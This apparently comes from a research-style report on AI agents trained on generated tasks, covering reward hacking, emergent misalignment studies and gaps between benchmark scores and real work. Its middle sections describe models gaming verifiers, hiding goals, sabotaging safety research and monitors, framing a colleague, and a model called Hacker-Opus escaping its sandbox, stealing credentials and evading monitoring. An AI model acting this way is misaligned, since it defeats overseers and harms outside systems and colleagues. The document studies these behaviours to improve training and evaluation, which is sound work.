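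They also checked 600 database questions by hand and corrected the 372 that had faults. Models trained on the original versions were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Repairing a collection is worthwhile when most of its tasks are faulty, but removing the last few faults may help much less, unless the agent can exploit them.

### The hard tasks that filters throw away

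As a practical rule, Reflection AI discarded terminal tasks that a strong model kept failing, though it acknowledges that such tasks aren't necessarily broken. A model can easily fail a valid but very hard task repeatedly through bad luck, so the rule removes the hardest valid tasks most often. It also limits the collection to tasks that an existing model can do at least occasionally.

The harm from removing hard tasks depends on the model being trained. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that the problems a model failed most often were the most valuable for GRPO. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found the opposite for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When trained only on the easier three of five levels of mathematics problems, the model scored 14.9% on the hardest level, compared with 12.5% after training on all five. A model of Beam's size is more likely to learn from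 hard tasks, so filtering them out may harm it more.

Developers can also make unsolved tasks usable. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes a method that gives a model privileged information during training, and applies it to 595 math problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts. *Agent World Model in the Wild* uses hints for a similar purpose, to show that a task is possible even when no agent can solve it unaided.

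Reflection AI was more careful with its software tasks during RL. When every rollout in a group failed, it used judge models to check whether the task was unclear, the environment was broken, the grading was wrong or the task was simply hard. A developer could set aside the tasks judged to be simply hard and retry them with a later model.

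## What a model learns from tasks it can cheat

Filters like Reflection AI's remove many of the tasks that an agent can cheat, but some get through. An agent that finds a way to cheat on one of them will probably get better at cheating on similar tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that after a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also hid its goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on something narrow leads to harmful behaviour in situations the training never covered.

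### Teaching a model to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues first taught a model several ways to cheat by making the verifier report success for code that didn't work. In one version of the experiment, they trained the model on synthetic documents that described these methods and were written to look like ordinary web text. In another, they described the methods in the prompt.

They then used RL to train the model on coding environments from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they were vulnerable to these methods. As training went on, they gave the model six tests unrelated to passing coding problems. In some, they asked about its goals and views. In others, they gave it chances to do harm, such as disrupting a monitoring system or framing a colleague.

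The model's misaligned behaviour rose sharply at the point in training when it learned to cheat. When asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its answers, typically planning to give a friendly reply that hid a harmful aim. It also tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time when asked to help build a detector for reward hacking.

The timing suggests that cheating caused the change, but other things also change during RL. The comparison models provide better evidence. The synthetic documents alone didn't make the model more misaligned, and the broader misalignment didn't appear when the researchers stopped the model from learning to cheat.

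### The narrow lesson and the broad one

There is plenty of evidence that models trained on tasks they can cheat learn the narrow lesson of cheating on similar tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of weakness in their verifiers. The researchers fine-tuned models on some of the weaknesses and tested them on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models cheated more on the weaknesses they hadn't been trained on, whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

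Cheating that does no harm in itself can teach a model to behave badly in general, even when there is nothing to cheat. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating that they had screened to remove harmful behaviour. The model still became broadly misaligned.

One possible explanation for why a model learns more than it needs to, also covered in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, comes from models trained on harmful content. Such a model can learn to misbehave only on the training subject if a penalty limits how far it drifts during training. But for the same size of change to the weights, a model that misbehaves across subjects fits the training data better. Becoming a bad assistant in general may therefore be an easier change than becoming one on a single subject.

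### Three remedies

Preventing the cheating worked, as the comparison showed. This is the most direct remedy, but it requires finding the weaknesses or recognising the cheating.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried safety training, which rewards a model for responses people would prefer. When the training used ordinary chat-style prompts, the model learned to behave well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. Training on a more varied set of prompts was effective.

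The third remedy, called inoculation prompting, kept the same tasks but added a line to the prompt during training that described cheating as acceptable or even desirable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment fell by 75–90%.

The proposed explanation is that models have learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad character. When a model cheats against its instructions and earns a reward, training makes it more like the kind of assistant that would do that. If the instructions allow cheating, a model that cheats is still following them. The evidence for this is fairly good, because the two versions differed by one line of the prompt and the model cheated at very high rates in both. So what the cheating meant in context seems to matter more than the act itself.

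Inoculation doesn't make the tasks any more useful, though. A model that passes a coding task by fooling the verifier still hasn't practised coding.

It may also make the remaining misalignment harder to find. A model could learn to misbehave only when its prompt resembles the training prompt, and it would then look safe in tests without a similar prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment in this way, so that it reappears only in certain contexts.

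### How far the finding reaches

The researchers made cheating unusually likely by choosing environments for their flaws and telling the model about those flaws in advance. The experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training produces the same result. Anthropic's environments and model weights are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment exactly.

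The closest attempt came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS on programming-contest problems, in an environment with deliberate weaknesses. In the version closest to Anthropic's main design, they wrote about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the cheats, trained four models on them, then ran RL twice on each with different random seeds.

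Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models gave misaligned responses on four of the six tests, along with the average across all six.

| Training run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | Other open questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
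| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25.0% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The four columns make up the whole average in every row, so the models must have scored about zero on the other two tests. In the first run, one test accounted for more than four-fifths of the total. These results are much less consistent across tests than Anthropic's, in which misalignment rose on every test.

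Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same way, but with the cheats disabled. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, because its comparison model had also become slightly more misaligned. Training on the synthetic documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any RL, which didn't happen in Anthropic's experiment. Some of the misalignment in the 32B model may therefore have come from reading about cheating rather than doing it.

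They also tested inoculation, training Olmo 7B with six different wordings of the instructions. The model learned to cheat under all six, and the worst results on the colleague and monitor tests came from wordings that allowed cheating, the opposite of what Anthropic found. This is weak evidence against inoculation, because each wording had only one run and misalignment was rare throughout. Golechha and colleagues agreed in a later discussion that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much.

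Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* cites a reproduction of emergent misalignment in open models in which RL with a judging model had a stronger effect than SFT on the same number of samples. But when researchers used RL to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on varied hackable coding tasks, without telling the models about the hacks, the models learned to cheat often but showed almost no broader misalignment. Telling a model during training that cheating was a sign of a broken, unsafe system didn't change this, although the proposed explanation for inoculation suggests it should have increased misalignment.

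Unlike the others, that training set had many kinds of weakness, and some of them required the model to work out a new cheat for each problem. The models may have learned a collection of tricks instead of a general attitude to cheating. Skipping the synthetic documents may also have mattered, or these models may respond differently to RL. However, both models did become broadly misaligned after SFT on insecure code.

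### A model that wanted the reward

Anthropic studied the question again in August 2026, this time without deliberately adding weaknesses to the environments. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They consider the resulting model a plausible stand-in for what normal training might produce if Anthropic hadn't worked to prevent cheating.

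The model, called Hacker-Opus, did more than fool verifiers. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it continued its attack after describing the target as real. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

However, Hacker-Opus behaved well in tests that had no clear grader and no misaligned way to earn a high score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue rewards beyond the task. Its written reasoning often put heavy emphasis on satisfying the grader, whereas the 2025 model reasoned about harmful goals even in a simple conversation. Hacker-Opus seems to have learned to get the reward by any available means, which is broader than cheating on coding tasks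 but narrower than general malice.

The model Hacker-Opus was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack, so the hackable training is a likely cause, but Hacker-Opus had also had a great deal of extra RL. A second model trained for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would show how much of the change came from the flaws.

Hacker-Opus's misalignment was also very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. Released models have presented the same difficulty. After investigating incidents in cybersecurity testing, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour.

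### How often current models cheat

Released models vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 20 models on ordinary agent tasks. The tests use 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with a scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

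The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
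| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates don't show that flawed training tasks caused the cheating. The models also differ in size, training data and safety training, and some of what Gray Swan counts, such as deleting a colleague's file, could come from carelessness. A low rate doesn't prove that the training tasks were good either, because later safety training can suppress cheating in some situations but not others.

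### One flaw in thousands of tasks

Generated tasks are especially prone to this problem because a generator often makes many tasks from one template. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 tasks from each of ten templates. If the script that builds the task folder leaves the correct answers behind in two of those templates, all 2,000 tasks made from them have the same weakness.

Suppose also that the agent stumbles on the answer list in one rollout out of 5,000. In eight rollouts on a single flawed task, the agent has a 0.16% chance of finding the list at least once. Across 2,000 tasks with the same flaw, there are 16,000 rollouts, and the chance rises to about 96%. If the 2,000 tasks had unrelated flaws, each equally hard to find, the agent would make about as many discoveries, but each trick would work on only one task. With a shared flaw, every discovery makes the agent more likely to cheat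 on all the other tasks.

The experiments at Anthropic and AISI resemble the case where tasks share a flaw, since the same few cheats worked on many problems. A count of faulty tasks would not show whether the tasks share a flaw or each have a different one.

The training score can make the result look like progress. Say the agent starts by honestly solving 40% of the tasks from every template. It then learns to copy the answers in the two flawed templates and passes all of those tasks, while its honest success rate on the other eight falls to 36%. Its average score is now

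0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 100% = 48.8%.

The score has risen by almost nine points while the agent has become worse at bookkeeping. Testing it on new tasks from the same ten templates wouldn't reveal the problem, because those tasks would have the same flaw.

Plotting each template's score separately would show two jumping to 100% while the rest declined. A jump like that can also mean the agent has mastered an easy template, so someone would still need to read some of the successful rollouts. EleutherAI's coding problems, which come with a secure verifier as well as exploitable ones, suggest a more systematic check. A developer could run a second, independently written verifier that doesn't affect the reward, and look for attempts that pass the first but fail the second.

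Repairing the template fixes every task made from it, so a shared flaw is easy to remove once someone finds it. But the repair doesn't undo what the agent has already learned. A developer who finds the flaw late may have to go back to a copy of the model saved before the cheating began.

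## Scores on generated tasks and performance in real work

An agent's average score on its training tasks can rise while it gets worse at the work those tasks represent, so developers also need to test it on real jobs. The Remote Labor Index does this with projects that professionals have already completed, mostly for paying clients. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

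### Paid projects and human judges

The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They excluded work that involves physical labour, a team or contact with the client, and anything they couldn't display in a web browser, which left 43 categories. They advertised for freelancers in each category and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including video, architecture and game development.

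Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9.

Three evaluators compare each of the agent's submissions with the professional's work, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried giving each project a detailed rubric, but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards. The rubrics in generated office tasks may have the same weakness.

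At launch, the best agent, Manus, completed about six of the 240 projects. The completed projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so they were cheaper than average. Many of the agents' failures were basic. About 36% of the submissions were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files.

The newer score doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of freelance work. The researchers left out content writing because models could already do much of it, which lowers the score. They also left out work that requires talking to clients, which probably raises it.

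### The same models on automatically scored tests

The table compares three models on tests with automatic verifiers, on two versions of FrontierCode, and on the Remote Labor Index. FrontierCode uses criteria written by software maintainers. The coding scores come from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* and *FrontierCode 2.0* (both 2026), and the Remote Labor Index score comes from Anthropic's announcement.

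| Test | Standard | GPT-6 Astra | SWE-2 | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Automatic tests | 89.9% | 92.8% | 88.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Automatic tests | 74.1% | 73.0% | 68.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Automatic tests | 57.9% | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Maintainers' criteria | 53.3% | 50.0% | 44.2% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Maintainers' criteria | 42.8% | 23.9% | 17.7% |
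| Remote Labor Index | Human judges | About 21% | – | – |

The automatic tests have the same form as a generated training set, although none of these tests is one. GPT-6 Astra passes nine in ten Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks but completes about one in five freelance projects.

Part of that gap is due to task difficulty. SWE-2 leads GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but scores less than half as much on Terminal-Bench 4, which also has automatic verifiers. A low score on real projects therefore doesn't prove that automatic scoring is the problem.

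The projects differ from the automatic tests in several other ways:

- **Length.** Mazeika and colleagues found that their projects took people more than twice as long as the tasks in comparable earlier benchmarks.
- **Files.** The projects involve 72 file types, including video, audio and 3D models, while most coding tasks involve text files.
- **Clarity.** One Terminal-Bench 4 task asks for a faster version of a graph library. It names the size of the hidden test graphs and requires a 5,000-fold speed-up. Freelance briefs rarely define success so exactly.
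- **Standard of success.** A program checks properties that someone listed in advance, while a client can reject work for any good reason.

Vague instructions are unlikely to explain most of the failures on the freelance work. The professionals who did the work supplied the briefs, and the researchers checked that the briefs were complete enough to use without asking questions.

A smaller test at Epoch AI also found a gap between benchmark scores and real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

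### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Real source material doesn't guarantee a good test. In 2024, OpenAI chose the issues in SWE-bench Verified from 1,699 candidates, each checked by three engineers. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't requested. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

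These percentages amount to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

A model can still pass a faulty test if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled which software version introduced the option.

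OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of some problems. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second model to judge whether it had. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

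### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

SWE-bench Verified's tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Maintainers decide which changes to merge into a project's main code. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

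The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency. To make that adjustment, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided the acceptance rate for each model's changes by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%. On average, automatic scores were 24 points higher than the adjusted scores.

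Some rejections were for poor style, but others were for changes that didn't fix the problem or broke other code. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't take the results as proof that they couldn't have done better. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for newer models.

METR found little sign that tests were too strict. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one issue. OpenAI's much higher figure comes from problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. OpenAI also looked for tests that reject working code, while METR counted an error only if a maintainer would merge the rejected change.

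FrontierCode builds the maintainer's standard into the test. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task writing problems and grading criteria for their own projects. Some of the criteria are "blocking", which means that failing one would stop a merge and gives the whole solution a score of zero. Solutions that pass get a weighted score for their quality. The average score is therefore

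score = share of solutions that pass × average quality score of those that pass.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on version 2.0, so at least 45.5% of its solutions must have passed every blocking criterion.

Version 2.0 of FrontierCode, from October 2026, puts more weight on requirements that a good programmer would infer. For example, if a bug report describes a fault in one part of the program and the same fault exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. The reference solutions change 67% more files than those in version 1.1. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the original version accepted bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI now recommends.

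FrontierCode's standard is stricter than ordinary practice. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and reviewers often found cases that the merged change had overlooked. An agent that fails FrontierCode may still write changes that a busy maintainer would accept.

AI judges aren't yet a reliable substitute for human evaluators. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Center for AI Safety tested AI judges on Remote Labor Index submissions. Judges calibrated on older models put newer ones in roughly the right order, but overrated GPT-5.5 about threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself. An agent trained with such a judge could learn to produce work that only looks finished.

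### Calendars with and without names

The wording of a task can change its difficulty even when the files and verifier stay the same. The AI company Turing built Calendar Gym to test whether agents can schedule meetings when they can see only part of other people's calendars. The agent has to find the right calendar, work out what it has permission to change and act in the right order. In this test, mentioned earlier, replacing exact identifiers with ordinary descriptions cut agents' success from about 90% to about 40%, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

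A developer who tested only the version with identifiers would conclude that the agent was nearly ready to use. At work, though, people say "the design team's calendar" and expect the agent to find it. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's "openness" as how much information the agent has to find for itself.

The 50-point difference is unusually direct evidence because the tasks were otherwise the same. But some of the difference could come from ambiguity. If two calendars fit the description, an agent that chooses the "wrong" one fails partly because the task is unclear. Asking a few people to identify the intended calendar from the same information would show how often this happens.

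### Which jobs the tests cover

Agents may also do badly at real work because developers have concentrated on other kinds of work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to 1,016 US occupations. GPT-5 matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to the jobs and skills in O\*NET, the government database that WorkGenesis also uses. In a check of 90 tasks, two people and GPT-5 agreed about 90% of the time.

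Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. The table shows three other fields that involve a lot of computer work but appear in few tasks.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The researchers suggest that developers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and answers are easy to check. People who generate training tasks have the same incentive.

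Adding more tasks doesn't necessarily improve coverage. WebShop's 12,251 tasks cover 8.7% of job fields, while GDPval's 220 tasks cover 47.8%. Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of job fields and 85.4% of skills. These percentages match 13 of 23 broad fields and 35 of 41 skills, so a field may count as covered even if the benchmarks include only a few of its tasks. Coverage of individual occupations is probably much lower.

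The study describes benchmarks rather than training sets, and it doesn't test whether agents do worse in the neglected fields. They may not, since skills an agent learns from programming may also help with legal work. Developers can use the results to decide where to look for weaknesses, but they can't tell from them how large those weaknesses are.

### Replacing simulated customers with people

In tasks that involve conversation, developers usually have another model play the person the agent talks to. Two studies replaced this simulated user with real people on τ-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from airline and shop customers, and kept the agent and the verifier the same.

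The larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found simulated customers easier to deal with than people. Three separate groups of people did every task, so the researchers could measure how much people differ from one another. They scored the simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour, their ratings and the agent's success rates with them matched the results with people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

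To compare success rates, the researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

error = Σ (share of tasks in group) × |success rate with simulator − success rate with people|.

The error was 0.172 when GPT-5.1 played the customer and 0.096 when GPT-4o did, compared with 0.081 between groups of people. The simulators differed from people most in style, such as politeness and length, but with the best simulators these differences barely affected how often the agent succeeded.

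A simulator can still give misleading results for particular tasks or customers. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the shop tasks. Changing the simulator changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones, so the errors could partly cancel out in an average. They were also worse stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

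### Telling four explanations apart

An agent that does well on generated tasks but badly in real work may have practised too few kinds of work, or it may depend on instructions that state every requirement. The verifier may also have given it credit for bad work, or the agent may have seen the test tasks or their answers during training. Each problem has a different remedy, so it is worth finding out which applies.

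A developer could test them by changing one thing at a time. The success rates below are invented for a bookkeeping agent.

| Test | Success rate | Likely cause of the drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated test tasks, scored by the original verifier | 80% | – |
| The same finished work, judged by accountants | 65% | Lenient scoring |
| New private tasks of the same kinds, judged by accountants | 60% | Leakage |
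| The new tasks again, worded as a colleague would put them | 40% | Overly explicit instructions |
| Kinds of bookkeeping missing from training, worded the same way | 30% | Narrow coverage |

The accountants shouldn't know who did the work, and some of it should come from people, as in METR's study. If they accept more of the agent's work than the verifier did, the verifier was too strict.

Each later step needs its own check. People should attempt both the old tasks and the new ones, because the new ones might be harder. They should also be able to understand the reworded requests. For the last step, the developer could train the agent on some of the missing kinds of work and test it again on fresh examples. If the drop disappears, narrow coverage was probably the cause.

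The test would need around 800 tasks per group to detect the 5-point drop for leakage. With 100 per group, the standard error of a difference between two separate groups is about 7 points, so a drop that small could easily be chance. Rescoring the same work or rewording the same tasks requires fewer tasks, because each task is compared with itself.

The order of the changes can matter too. An agent that has memorized the answer to a leaked task can ignore the instruction, so rewording that task might have no effect. In the table, the wording therefore changes only after private tasks have replaced the old ones.

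### Rapid gains on real projects

Defenders of synthetic tasks can reply that agents have also improved quickly at real work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, rose from 2.5% to 16.1% by July 2026 and to 41.3% by November, while developers were training agents on more and more generated tasks. Such a large rise would be surprising if that training had taught agents only to pass automatic tests.

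The rise is strong evidence that agents have improved, but it doesn't show how much synthetic tasks contributed. The newer models also differ in size, pretraining and the human-made data they learned from. The test conditions also changed. At launch, an attempt at a project cost $2.34 on average. By July, according to 新智元, agents had 24 hours and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. A second agent also inspected their results as a demanding client would and sent them back for correction.

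Comparing a model before and after training is more informative. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning. SWE-2 scored 4.5 points higher than Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 6.2 points higher on FrontierCode 2.0, so the gain wasn't confined to automatic tests. But this comparison measures the effect of all that training, not just the synthetic tasks. The experiment with copied websites better isolated the effect of training on generated tasks, though it mostly tested simple look-up tasks on live sites.

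A direct test would be to train two copies of one model with the same amount of compute, one on synthetic tasks and the other on tasks written by people, and then run both on the Remote Labor Index with the same tools and budget. If each copy succeeded on about 40% of the 240 projects, its score would have a standard error of about 3 points. The experiment could therefore miss a modest difference unless the developer trained several copies on each kind of task and tested them all.
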